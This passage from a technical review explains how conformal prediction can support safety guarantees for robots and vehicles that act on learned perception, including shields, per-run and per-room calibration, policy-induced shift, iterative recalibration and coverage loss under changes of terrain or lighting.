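where γ is the lowest probability that an allowed action keeps a safe system safe when the state is known. The factor β applies after every possible history, which is what allows the multiplication. The intervals also describe each state separately, so the result does not depend on how often a policy visits each state.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. States, actions and observations must be finite in number, the initial state must be safe, and the engineers must know exactly how the system moves. Each observation must also be a fresh draw that depends only on the current state. A long shadow violates this last assumption. If it makes the network output "centreline" ten times in a row, the shield treats one piece of evidence as ten, and its belief becomes far too confident.

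The experiments used γ = 1, so even at the highest threshold tested, β = 0.95, the certificate for a 20-step taxiing run is only 0.95^20, or 35.8%. In 200 simulated runs per condition, the aircraft avoided failure in 66% of runs when the simulator drew the perception probabilities at random from their intervals, and in 73% when it set them to cause as many failures as possible. Both figures count stuck runs as free of failure. Certifying 95% over 20 steps would require a β of about 0.997, which would block even more actions.

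Scarbro and Mangal used reinforcement learning to train the policy in these tests. It received a reward of 10 for completing the run and 0.1 for each step survived, and a penalty of 10 for failing. They trained it without the shield, which during the tests replaced each forbidden action with a random allowed one.

In a direct comparison on simulated taxiing, each shield ran at the setting that gave it the fewest failures. The conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs, got stuck in 85.5% and finished safely in only 2%. The interval shield failed in 32%, got stuck in 46% and finished safely in 22%. The conformal shield did better if stopping is safe, but it is little help if the aircraft has to reach its destination. Even at the setting that let it finish the most runs, it completed 25% and failed in about three quarters, while a simpler shield that tracks a single belief completed 38%.

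The interval shield requires so much computation that it was practical on problems with 16 and 50 states, but not on those with 82 and 344. Scarbro and Mangal also tested a faster version that samples possible beliefs. It ran on all four problems, but they do not claim the same guarantee for it.

### One score for each run

Conformal prediction can establish the perception premise directly if each calibration point is a whole run instead of an image. A run's score is its largest perception error. If a new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, the usual threshold bounds its largest error, and therefore every error in the run, with probability at least 1 − α. Images within a run may depend on one another in any way.

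The number of steps no longer appears in the calculation. For a 5% limit, the minimum is 19 calibration runs, whether a run has ten steps or a thousand. Someone still has to label every image in those runs, so 19 runs of 1,000 steps take about as much labelling as the 19,999 images that the union bound requires. But 19 runs are much easier to collect than 19,999, and adding more makes the threshold depend less on one unlucky case.

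The drawback is that the worst moment of a run sets the error margin for all of it. If the camera is accurate on the straight and poor at a corner, the controller has to allow for the corner's errors everywhere. Geng and colleagues reduce this unnecessary margin by dividing the state space into M regions. A run's score in each region is its largest error there, and each region has its own threshold at level α_i. The levels add up to α, so by the union bound all the thresholds hold throughout the run with probability at least 1 − α. With seven regions and equal shares of a 5% limit, each region gets about 0.7%, compared with about 0.06% per step if the limit were divided over 90 steps.

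Geng and colleagues use reachability analysis to establish the control premise. A program starts from all permitted initial states and computes every state the system could reach at each step with any perception error within the bounds. If none of these states is unsafe, the controller is safe whenever the bounds hold. Both premises are then established, so the probability of a violation in the run is at most α.

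The tests used two simulated vehicles, with a 95% target for the whole run. The first, Mountain Car, is a standard reinforcement-learning problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. One network estimates the car's position from an image, and a second, with two hidden layers of 16 units, chooses the thrust. The other vehicle is a model racing car that takes a corner using laser range measurements and a fixed steering rule. The comparison method lets the error bound vary with time instead of state.

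| | Mountain Car, by state | Mountain Car, by time | Racing car, by state | Racing car, by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per run | 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| Total size of the reachable sets | 4.360 | 5.508 | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Test runs with every error within bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Smallest verified distance to a wall | – | – | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours | 213 hours | 196 hours |

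On Mountain Car, bounds that depend on the state shrank the reachable sets by about a fifth but took five times as long to compute. This required enough regions, since with only two the sets were much larger than those of the time-based method. On the racing car, the difference in size was negligible, and the method added about a centimetre of verified distance from the wall.

The racing result is a full safety guarantee. With probability at least 95%, the car stays more than 20 cm from every wall for the entire run. The guarantee holds for a simulated car whose tyres never slip. Geng and colleagues also describe the Mountain Car experiment as a test of distribution shift, because they blurred the images after training the perception network. But the calibration runs had the same blur as the test runs, so exchangeability held, and the experiment did not show what happens when it fails.

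A rover with a hazard map would need a different score, because the size of an error in a map gives little information about its location. One candidate is the highest cutoff that would have marked every hazard pixel within the rover's reach during the run. With a threshold on that score, the mask would cover all of those pixels for the whole run with probability 1 − α. A shield that blocks every marked pixel could then supply the control premise, apart from wheel slip. However, the mask might become too large to be useful. COPPOL's largest masks still missed craters, so a cutoff low enough to catch nearly all of them would probably mark most of the ground.

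The calibration runs must also come from the controller the engineers intend to use, and Geng and colleagues generated all of theirs that way. This is straightforward for a fixed steering rule, but a policy that learns from the calibrated mask cannot supply the calibration runs because it does not exist until calibration is over.

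## How the policy changes what the camera sees

Engineers who need calibration images before the policy exists must record them with another driver, such as a person, an older policy or a program that moves at random. The harm from the resulting policy-induced shift depends on where the new policy takes the camera.

If each view contains one hazard, the detector's overall miss rate is an average over kinds of view:

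miss rate under policy π = Σ_v d_π(v) · m(v).

Here m(v) is the detector's miss rate in views of kind v, and d_π(v) is the share of views of that kind when the policy π drives. The policy determines d_π but doesn't affect m.

Suppose a detector misses 40% of the hazards in narrow gaps between rocks, where the camera sees them from close up and only in part, and 2% of the hazards everywhere else. The calibration driver prefers open ground, so gaps make up 5% of the views:

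0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.9%.

That meets a limit of 5%. The trained policy then discovers that the gaps are short cuts, and they come to make up half of its views:

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 2% = 21%.

The detector and the site have not changed. If the engineers retested the detector with the calibration driver, they would get 3.9% again, so they would notice no difference until the new policy drove.

A policy that keeps well clear of rocks may instead record easier images than the calibration driver did, which makes the prediction sets larger than necessary. COPPOL partly avoids this problem because its satellite image stays the same wherever the rover goes, but the policy still determines which of the mask's errors the rover encounters.

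### Why a search for reward finds missed hazards

A policy does not visit ground at random. It looks for ground that appears free, and missed hazards appear free.

Suppose a site has 100 gaps, and wire blocks 90 of them. The detector finds the wire in 90% of the blocked gaps and never reports wire in an open one. The map then marks 19 gaps as free, of which 10 are open and 9 are blocked. A policy that picks at random from these 19 will hit wire 47% of the time, even though the detector misses only 10% of the wires, as guaranteed. The rover's risk depends on the share of gaps marked free that are actually blocked, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

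Maximising reward can raise the risk further. If the 9 missed wires hang across the shortest routes, the policy will choose those 9 gaps over the 10 open ones. The missing pixel in the stream had the same effect.

### One score for a whole room

One solution is to make the calibration independent of the policy. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) require a detector to be right from every position in a room, so it doesn't matter which positions a policy chooses.

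Their robot walks through a room with chairs to reach a goal. A pre-trained network called 3DETR uses the depth camera's measurements to draw three-dimensional boxes around the chairs. The boxes may be too small or out of place, so the calibration enlarges all of them by the same margin q on every side. For calibration room i, let A_i be the space inside the true boxes and B_{s,i} the space inside the boxes that the network draws from position s. The room's nonconformity score is

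U_i = the smallest q for which A_i ⊆ B_{s,i} + q from every position s.

The score is the largest expansion the boxes need from any position in the room. If they need an extra 10 cm from most positions but 90 cm from one, the score is 90 cm. If the network draws no box for a chair, another chair's box has to grow until it covers the missed chair, which produces a very high score. Chairs hidden from a position don't count there, and the planner has to treat hidden space as unknown.

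The remaining steps are those of split conformal prediction, with rooms in place of images. Dixit and colleagues used 400 simulated rooms and a tolerance ε of 15%. They wanted 99% confidence that their one calibration set would give 85% coverage. By the Beta distribution described earlier, the threshold must then be roughly the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st. This gave a margin of 0.75 m.

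Two propositions follow, both with 99% confidence over the draw of calibration rooms:

- **Perception:** in a new room, the probability that the enlarged boxes fail to cover a visible obstacle from any position is at most ε.
- **Safety:** if a safe planner uses these boxes, the probability of a collision in a new room is at most ε.

The safety proposition relies on the previous section's argument that correct sets lead to safe runs. Neither proposition depends on where the robot goes, so engineers can calibrate before the policy exists and retrain the policy later without recalibrating.

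Boxes with an extra 75 cm on every side would block much of a room. To recover space, the robot combines its views with a filter:

occupied space now = occupied space before ∩ newly predicted occupied space.

If every prediction contains the true chairs, their intersection does too. The extra space predicted around a chair differs between viewpoints, so the intersection shrinks quickly as the robot walks. The filter requires all the predictions to be right together, which the score per room provides. A single wrong prediction can remove a chair from the map, and later correct ones can't restore it.

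### What the robots did

Dixit and colleagues simulated 100 new rooms, each with one to five chairs and a goal about 7 m away. With their method, the robot had no collisions but reached the goal slightly less often than with the baselines. They also fine-tuned the network on some of the calibration rooms. With 200 rooms for tuning and 200 for calibration, the margin fell to 0.64 m and the robot reached the goal in 94% of rooms. With 300 for tuning and 100 for calibration, the smaller calibration set required a more conservative threshold, so the margin rose to 0.93 m and the completion rate dropped to 76%.

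In tests of these fine-tuned versions, the map wrongly showed part of a chair as free space in only 1% or 2% of rooms, well below the 15% tolerance. A large gap is expected because the score accounts for the worst position in a room, while a single walk visits only a few positions. Making the score independent of the policy therefore leaves much less free space on the map.

The main baseline also used conformal prediction, but it bounded the miss rate averaged over rooms and positions, and its margin was only 5 cm. Dixit and colleagues counted a misdetection whenever the map showed part of a chair as free at any point in a trial, and on this measure the baseline exceeded every tolerance they tried. They attribute this to the shift in the positions visited, but the baseline would have done badly even without it, because each trial included many views. The robot took a new observation at least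 every half second for up to 140 seconds. If each view had a 15% chance of error and errors were independent, 96% of trials would have at least one error within 20 views.

A test that changed only the planner better isolates the policy's effect. In one setting, the planner gave equal weight to the distance already covered and the distance still to go. In the other, it gave ten times more weight to the distance still to go. The table shows the share of trials with each kind of failure.

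| Method | Equal weights: misdetections | Equal weights: collisions | More weight on the goal: misdetections | More weight on the goal: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over positions | 54% | 14% | 64% | 2% |
| One score per room | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The baseline's misdetections rose when the planner changed, as the theory of policy-induced shift predicts, though with 100 rooms per setting a rise of ten points could be chance. Its collisions fell sharply, which contradicts Dixit and colleagues' statement that a larger shift led to more collisions for the baseline. The planner affects safety, but a count of perception errors is not enough to tell whether changing it makes the system more or less safe.

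For the physical trials, Dixit and colleagues used a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog, in 30 layouts of four to eight real chairs. Each method ran once in each layout, with margins from the simulation. With one score per room, the robot stayed safe in 90% of trials, against a target of 85%. With the baseline, it hit a chair in half of the trials, and its map contained a misdetection in every one. They also report a higher success rate for their method, with paths of similar length. With only 30 trials, though, 27 safe runs are compatible with a true rate from about 73% to 98%.

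### The conditions behind the guarantee

The obstacles have to stand still. If a person steps into space that the robot has already cleared, the filter will never mark it as occupied again, because an intersection can only shrink.

The robot must also know its own position, since it combines boxes from many viewpoints in one map. A 20 cm position error shifts the boxes by 20 cm and uses up part of the margin. Dixit and colleagues can include sensor errors in the calibration by treating them as part of the room, provided the error at each position stays the same over time. They only outline the extension needed for errors that vary over time.

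"Any safe planner" here means only a planner that rejects every action after which the robot could not stay within the known free space. COPPOL's policy would qualify only if a shield enforced this rule and accounted for how the robot moves.

The formula requires correct boxes from every position, but the researchers checked only a fixed set of 2,000 positions. If these were spread evenly over the 8 m by 8 m floor, neighbouring positions would be about 18 cm apart. The robot also takes images between them, and the proof does not cover those images. This may matter little if detection changes smoothly with position, but a network can detect a chair from one spot and miss it from the next.

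Finally, new rooms must come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms. The physical robot trials did not meet this condition, because the calibration rooms were simulated and had at most five chairs. The 90% result is evidence that the margin carried over to real rooms, but the safety proposition did not guarantee that it would. Outdoors, the method would need hundreds of sites with every hazard mapped, and the detector's output from thousands of positions at each site. Collecting this data is realistic mainly in simulation.

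### Recalibrating until the data settle

Covering every position doesn't help when people or vehicles react to the robot, because a new policy then changes their behaviour as well as the robot's viewpoint. An alternative is to accept that a calibration is valid for only one policy and to control what happens when the policy changes.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) studies a loop of driving and recalibrating for simulated vehicles, similar to the one Scarbro and colleagues proposed for their shield. A network predicts where the other vehicles will go, and a planner keeps its own vehicle at least a distance q from the predicted positions, with a separate q for each number of steps ahead. When the vehicle keeps a greater distance, the others drive differently, which changes the prediction errors and makes q out of date.

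In each round, the vehicle drives with the current margins and records 250 new runs. Conformal prediction turns the largest errors in those runs into new margins q̂, and the method blends them with the old ones:

q_new = (1 − γ) · q_old + γ · q̂,

with γ at 0.8 or 0.9. The loop stops when the margins hardly change. At a true fixed point, the margins produce the same behaviour from which they came. The guarantee applies there: for each number of steps ahead, the prediction error stays within its margin throughout a run with probability at least 1 − ε. The rounds before that have no such guarantee.

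Two constants determine whether the loop converges. L_MPC limits how far the distribution of runs moves when the margins change by one unit, and L_CP limits how far the margins move when the distribution changes by one unit. If L_MPC · L_CP is below 1, the loop converges to a single fixed point. If the product is 0.5, for example, each unblended round at least halves the remaining distance to that point. Binny and Dixit argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild assumptions. L_MPC depends on how strongly the other vehicles react, which engineers rarely know.

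The tolerance was 15% with two vehicles and 10% with three. In the table, "success" means reaching the goal in time without a collision, and "outside" is the share of predictions whose error exceeded the margin.

| Method | Two vehicles: collisions | Success | Outside | Three vehicles: collisions | Success | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margins | 43.0% | 57.0% | – | 35.2% | 24.5% | – |
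| One calibration | 0.0% | 90.5% | 0.3% | 2.3% | 88.5% | 40.4% |
| Repeated calibration | 0.5% | 96.5% | 12.4% | 1.0% | 87.5% | 11.0% |
| Repeated, with the predictor retrained | 1.5% | 97.0% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 7.1% |

Calibrating only once made the margins far too wide with two vehicles, which sometimes blocked each other, and far too narrow with three vehicles that all used margins. Repeated calibration corrected most of this, but with three vehicles 11% of predictions still fell outside the margins. A margin that holds for whole runs with probability 90% should leave at most 10% of single predictions outside, and usually fewer. When Binny and Dixit ran more rounds with three vehicles, the margins began to move again. The fixed point was unstable, so the convergence theorem does not support the result. Retraining the predictor in every round worked better.

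### Widening the margin before an update

If the early rounds are dangerous, a rover needs a guarantee that holds before convergence. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) provides one for every round by widening the margin before each policy change.

In the main example, a car has to pass a pedestrian who moves away from it. The planner predicts the pedestrian's path and keeps the car at least 0.8 m outside a tube of radius r around that path. Conformal prediction uses many runs of the current plan to set r to a value q that fits the pedestrian's behaviour under that plan. Suppose the next plan changes each control input by at most D, and each unit of change moves the pedestrian by at most β. Then each prediction error grows by at most βD, so a radius of q + βD is wide enough for the next plan.

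The difficulty is that the next plan, and therefore D, depends on the new radius. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that the plan changes by at most L per unit of radius, and they write κ = βL. When q is smaller than the old radius, the smallest safe choice is

r_new = (q + κ · r_old) / (1 + κ).

In a second study, with simulated quadcopters, the old radius was 8 m, q was about 1.31 m and κ was 0.6. The formula gives a new radius of (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6, or about 3.82 m. Recalibration without the correction would have cut the radius to 1.31 m at once.

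With α = 0.1, we have 95% confidence over the recorded runs that a round's plan is safe for a whole run with probability at least 90%. The confidence applies to one round at a time. Over 20 rounds, the 5% allowances for error add up to 100%, so the union bound gives no assurance that the guarantee held in all of them. The engineers also need a safe starting radius and a true upper bound on how strongly the pedestrian reacts. They can estimate that reaction from data, but the theorem doesn't cover an estimate that is too low.

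In the car study, the radius shrank to about 0.78, and the tube kept containing the pedestrian's path at the target rate. With recalibration but no correction, the containment rate fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only after the radius had settled. The rate also ended near zero with a single calibration and no updates.

The quadcopter study is closer to a learned driving policy. A reinforcement-learning policy that ignored the other aircraft chose the actions, and a safety filter changed them as little as possible. The radius fell from 8 m to about 1 m while the reward rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. But every method, including those without the correction, avoided all collisions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other aircraft, which had learned to avoid collisions themselves and hardly reacted to the policy changes. The safety guarantee does not need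 convergence, but the convergence theorem requires κ below 1/3, so it does not explain why the radius settled at κ = 0.6.

The same group extended the idea to errors in a robot's model of its own motion, in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026). A control barrier function (CBF) is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and the controller limits how fast its value can fall. A control Lyapunov function (CLF) is used similarly to bring a system to rest at a target. To allow for model error, the controller adds a margin r, which engineers can set by conformal prediction.

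An example from the paper shows how a calibrated margin can cause an accident. A system must keep its position x at or above zero. The controller's model is dx/dt = u, where u is the command, but the true motion is dx/dt = −(1 + x)u, so each command moves the system in the opposite direction from the one the model predicts. The engineers calibrate with a constant negative command, which raises x and is safe in every run, and they set a margin r from the recorded model errors. The new controller must satisfy u + γx ≥ r, where γ is a positive constant. At the edge of the safe region, where x = 0, it therefore commands at least r, which pushes the system out. A larger margin would make the controller push harder. The model error at the edge is 2u, at least twice the margin.

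Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prevent this with a shift budget, a limit on how much the model error may grow from one policy to the next. Each new policy then stays safe for a whole run with the chosen probability. To set the budget, engineers need a bound on how much changing the policy can affect the system's runs, even though the system's true motion is unknown. The researchers demonstrate the method in three case studies.

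For a rover's camera, the matching constant would limit how fast perception errors grow as the viewpoint moves. If a detector finds a rock from one spot but misses it from half a metre further on, the constant has to be large.

### Capping the change in the policy

Engineers may not know how pedestrians, motors or detectors will respond to a new policy, but they can compute the probability of each action under the old and new policies. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on this difference in knowledge.

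The method starts from a policy π₀ whose expected loss is known to be at most α. The loss can be the violation itself, for example 1 if an action breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't, so the method needs no separate perception guarantee. Further training produces a policy π with higher rewards and unknown risk. The deployed policy is a compromise between them:

π_β(a | x) is proportional to min(π(a | x), β · π₀(a | x)).

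Suppose the safe policy chooses three actions with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the new policy assigns them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. With β = 5, the caps are 4.5, 0.45 and 0.05, so only the third action exceeds its cap. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11. The third action's probability drops from 0.6 to about 0.11 because the safe policy rarely took it, so there is little evidence about it. A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large one gives the new policy.

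To choose β, the method reuses the losses recorded under the safe policy. If the compromise would take an action ten times as often as the safe policy did, each recorded case of that action counts ten times. The weights w_i, including one for the unknown next case, add up to 1, and the condition is

Σ w_i · L_i + w_max · B ≤ α.

B, the largest possible loss, stands in for the loss on the next case. The search starts from a small β and stops before the first value that breaks the condition. Estimating the risk of every candidate and picking the least conservative one that looks safe would favour candidates whose estimated risk happens to be too low.

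The guarantee is

E[loss] ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε′,

where ε′ measures how much β would change, relative to its size, if one calibration case were replaced by another. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε′ = 0.05, the bound is 14.5%.

In a test that imitated the design of biological molecules, a language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols. The share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80% without the cap but followed the chosen limit with it. At limits above 60%, the capped policies also found slightly better sequences, probably because they wasted fewer trials. On three regression datasets, where the policy chose which data to learn from next, the method kept violations at the 20% target.

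None of these experiments involves a moving vehicle, and extending the guarantee to one is hard. The guarantee assumes that the policy doesn't influence the distribution of situations it acts in, but on a drive, each turn affects the next image. One could treat a whole run as a single action, but then the probability ratios between the new policy and the safe one multiply. If the new policy makes each of 100 choices 1.1 times as likely as the safe policy did, the whole run becomes about 13,800 times as likely, and the recorded runs provide very little evidence about it. If the safe policy never enters narrow gaps, its runs provide no evidence about them.

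*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with Conformal Policy Control, makes two objections to the earlier paper. The first is that its theorem requires exact weights, which take into account every order in which the data could have arrived. These weights are impossible to compute for long histories, and the earlier paper does not show how closely its practical substitutes approximate them. The second is that its guarantee is an average over calibration sets, like that of split conformal prediction, so an unlucky set can still lead to a dangerous policy.

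Guo and colleagues approximate the weights with a faster algorithm and add the same safety margin to each candidate's estimated risk. With probability 1 − δ, the margin covers the worst underestimate among all the candidates, so picking the least conservative one no longer introduces a bias. If no candidate passes, the system uses a fallback policy whose risk is known to be at most α. The list of candidates must be finite, and every action must keep some minimum probability.

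The resulting guarantee, P(risk of the chosen policy > α) ≤ δ, applies to the policy that the engineers deploy, but it holds only in the limit of unlimited data, whereas the earlier bound holds for finite samples. The new weights are also approximations, though Guo and colleagues measured the error and found it small. In tests on breast cancer diagnosis, stock selection and safety questions for a language model, their method had the lowest risk of those compared and stayed within the limit as often as intended. On medical questions, the selection rule from Conformal Policy Control exceeded the risk limit on too many calibration sets, as expected from the second objection. Guo and colleagues leave safe exploration in reinforcement learning, where the policy's actions determine what it sees next, to future work.

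## What new terrain and lighting do to the guarantee

A change in environment can break the coverage guarantee just by changing how often familiar scenes appear, as happened with the rover whose prediction sets failed in shade.

### A good average and a bad night

Suppose engineers calibrate a rover's detector on images of which 90% show daylight and 10% show night. The prediction sets contain the truth for 97% of the day images and 27% of the night images:

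0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 27% = 90%.

The detector meets its 90% coverage target, but on a mission that takes place entirely at night, its coverage is 27%, even though night images are no harder than they were during calibration.

A test on new images with a similar mix of day and night would not expose the problem. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) describes a deliberately unbalanced test set of 1,000 day images and 100 night images from BDD100K, a dataset of 100,000 road scenes. At the rates above, coverage on that set would be 90.6%. Scoring the night images separately would expose the failure, because 100 images are enough to estimate coverage at night to within about nine percentage points.

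Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, found a less extreme case in real photographs. They ran a pre-trained object detector, YOLOv8x, on DAWN, a set of about 1,000 images of traffic in fog, rain, snow and sand. They used conformal risk control to set the detector's confidence threshold, with a limit of 20% on the average share of objects missed. With one threshold for all four conditions, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded the limit for fog in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. With a separate threshold for each condition, it missed about 19% in all four. But using separate thresholds on a vehicle requires identifying the current condition, and the researchers' attempts to do this from the camera image failed to isolate fog.

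*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) reports a similar problem. Standard conformal prediction missed its target in some of the many test environments created by mixing 26 groups of data in random proportions.

### How much coverage a shift can cost

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the smallest share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

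Let P be the distribution of the true label's nonconformity score in the calibration conditions, and Q its distribution in the new conditions. A prediction set contains the truth exactly when this score is no higher than the threshold τ, so coverage is the probability of a single event. By the definition of the distance, Q cannot give that event much less probability than P does:

Q(score ≤ τ) ≥ P(score ≤ τ) − d_TV(P, Q).

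Averaged over calibration sets, the first term on the right is at least 1 − α. Therefore

coverage in the new conditions ≥ 1 − α − d_TV(P, Q).

The night mission shows that the loss can be this large. Day and night coverage differ by 0.97 − 0.27 = 0.70. If no other event differs more in probability between day and night scores, the distance between them is 0.70. The calibration mix contains 10% night images, so its distance from a pure night mission is 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63. The bound is then 0.90 − 0.63 = 0.27, which equals the actual coverage.

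The same reasoning applies to conformal risk control, where Taylor and colleagues note that the limit on the expected loss rises by the distance times the largest possible loss. COPPOL's largest possible loss is 1, so the expected share of hazard pixels it misses on new ground is at most α plus the distance. Engineers who know an upper limit on the distance can enlarge the prediction sets to compensate, a result that *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) takes from Barber and colleagues (2023).

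The effect on the guarantee depends on how far the scores move. Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, point out that two sets of images can look quite different without reducing coverage, as long as the network makes similar errors on both. They add that engineers can't measure the distance between the scores without labelled images from the new conditions. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining a loss of coverage than for predicting one.

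Long and colleagues tested two shifts with a simple rule that predicts where a vehicle will be in six seconds by assuming it keeps its speed and heading. Moving from Boston to Singapore hardly mattered, with a 90th-percentile error of 23.9 m in one city and 23.7 m in the other. Moving from vehicles driving straight to vehicles making turns raised that error from 20.2 m to 29.7 m, and coverage fell to 66.9% against a target of 90%. Turning mattered more than the change of city because the rule's errors depend on how vehicles move.

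A shift can also raise coverage. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test on the same driving dataset, nuScenes, that used slow traffic for calibration. Coverage was 89.7% on slow traffic and 99.8% on fast traffic, which follows straighter paths. A single test from the harder case to the easier one can't establish the paper's conclusion that coverage never falls when speed changes. Coverage would probably have fallen if fast traffic had been used for calibration and slow traffic for testing.

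### From coverage to the safety of a run

A violation is an event too, so the argument carries over to safety. Suppose engineers have certified that a system's violation rate is at most ε at the old site. Let R_old and R_new be the distributions of whole runs at the two sites, including the terrain, the images, the actions and the vehicle's motion. Then

P(violation at the new site) ≤ ε + d_TV(R_old, R_new).

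This bound is correct, but it quickly becomes useless because small differences between images add up over a run. Suppose 1% of images at the new site show snow, independently of one another, and none did at the old site. The chance that a run of 500 images includes snow is then 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%, at the new site and zero at the old one, so the distance between the runs is at least 0.993. With ε = 0.01, the bound on the violation rate is above 100%. If the new terrain is snow everywhere, the first image is enough to tell the sites apart, and the distance is 1.

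The rover can stay safe even when the distance is large, because the distance counts every difference between runs, including those that don't affect safety. Suppose a rover moves from grey sand to red sand with the same slopes, rocks and grip, and its network ignores colour. One image is enough to tell which site a run came from, so the distance is 1. But the rover drives exactly as before, so its violation rate is still at most ε.

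Engineers can get a smaller distance by comparing fewer features of each run. *When Environments Shift* (2026) compares only a nonconformity score that covers prediction errors at all time steps of a run, and assumes a limit on how far the distribution of that score moves. Red sand would leave such a score unchanged, but a safety guarantee also needs the control premise, which may fail on ice. At the extreme, engineers could compare only whether a violation occurred. The distance would then be the difference between the two violation rates, so they would already have to know the rate at the new site.

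An uncorrected method that has lost its guarantee may still meet its target under a shift if it is cautious enough. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) predicts during a run whether the system will meet a formal requirement. In one experiment with shifted data and an 80% target, uncorrected versions still reached 80%, which the paper attributes to their cautious design.

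### Two worlds with the same images

Comparing two imaginary worlds shows why even a better method would have to give up almost all its usefulness to keep its guarantee under every possible shift.

In two possible worlds, the rover's engineers have the same calibration data from the old site, and the new site produces the same images. Many of these images show dark patches, which are shadows on firm ground in world A and deep water in world B. Any method receives identical data in both worlds, so it produces identical prediction sets.

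To have 90% coverage on images of dark patches, the sets must include "firm" at least 90% of the time in world A and "water" at least 90% of the time in world B. Since the sets are the same in both worlds, at least 80% of them must include both labels, and for a general α the share is at least 1 − 2α. These sets are valid in both worlds, but the rover can rarely use them to tell whether it can drive on.

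The same argument limits the policy directly. Suppose every route to the goal crosses a dark patch. The rover's observations are the same in both worlds until its wheels touch the patch, so it enters one with the same probability p in each. In world B, entering a patch is a violation, so p is the violation rate. Guaranteeing a violation rate of at most 1% in both worlds therefore requires p to be at most 1%. The rover would then reach its goal in at most 1% of runs in world A, where the ground is safe.

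A radar or mechanical probe that can tell water from shadow would produce different observations in the two worlds. Without such a sensor, engineers need an assumption that rules out one of them. They might assume covariate shift, which rules out world B if nearly all such patches at the old site were shadows, but unlabelled images can't confirm that assumption.

Medical imaging has the same difficulty. *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (2026) does not assume that the relation between scans and correct labels stays the same under a clinical shift. It notes that correcting only for the mix of scans may not be enough, and it recertifies the system on labelled local data, which clinics may already have from planning radiotherapy.

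### Measured losses

In each of the following tests, calibration took place under one set of conditions and testing under another.

| Study | Calibration | Test | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | Clean photographs | Slight artificial noise | 90% coverage | 87% |
| Long and colleagues | Clean photographs | Severe artificial noise | 90% coverage | 50% |
| Chenni and colleagues | Computer-generated images | Model spacecraft in diffuse light | 90% coverage | 80.4% |
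| Chenni and colleagues | Computer-generated images | Model spacecraft in direct light | 90% coverage | 66.0% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Roads on clear days | Roads at night | At most 20% of objects missed | 28–36% missed |

**Artificial corruption.** Long and colleagues used ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions at five levels of severity to ordinary photographs. The corruptions change a photograph's appearance but not its label, so the tests isolate the effect of appearance. The network they tested recognises 1,000 kinds of object. In each of 200 trials, they calibrated it on 1,000 clean images and tested it on corrupted versions of the other 49,000. The two noise results in the table are for the lowest and highest severity.

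The researchers also tried five methods that allow for a shift of a stated size. Under the mildest motion blur, these raised coverage from 87.4% to between 90.7% and 96.7%, but the median size of the prediction sets grew from 1.8 labels to between 2.5 and 10.7. The method with the largest sets was uninformative in 34% of trials, because its threshold was so high that every set contained all 1,000 labels. The best of the others kept coverage at 90% or more in nearly all trials at the two lowest severities of noise, blur and fog. At the highest severity, none reliably reached 90%. The method that reached it most often did so in roughly 40% of trials, and only by returning sets that contained every label.

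The comparison somewhat favours the corrected methods, because Long and colleagues chose the main correction so that one of these methods would reach 90% coverage at the lowest severity. Engineers at an unfamiliar site would have no such coverage result to tune the correction against.

Chenni and colleagues studied a network that locates 11 points on a spacecraft in a camera image. They used conformal prediction to turn those points into a set of possible positions and orientations. They trained and calibrated the network on computer-generated images, then tested it on 9,531 photographs of a physical model in a laboratory. Some were taken in diffuse light and others under a direct lamp that caused glare and strong reflections.

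The set of possible positions can fail in two ways. If no position fits all 11 points, the set is empty, and the operator at least gets a warning. If the set looks normal but excludes the true position, the failure is silent. At the 90% target, silent failures affected 8.0% of images in diffuse light and 18.1% in direct light.

With a 70% target, coverage in direct light was 1.5%, so the score distributions were at least about 0.68 apart. At that distance, the bound guarantees at most about 27% coverage for a 95% target, but the measured coverage was 96.8%. The real images usually scored higher than typical computer-generated ones but lower than the worst few percent, which set the threshold for the 95% target. A cautious threshold can therefore still meet its coverage target after a large shift, though nobody could have relied on this before seeing the labelled photographs.

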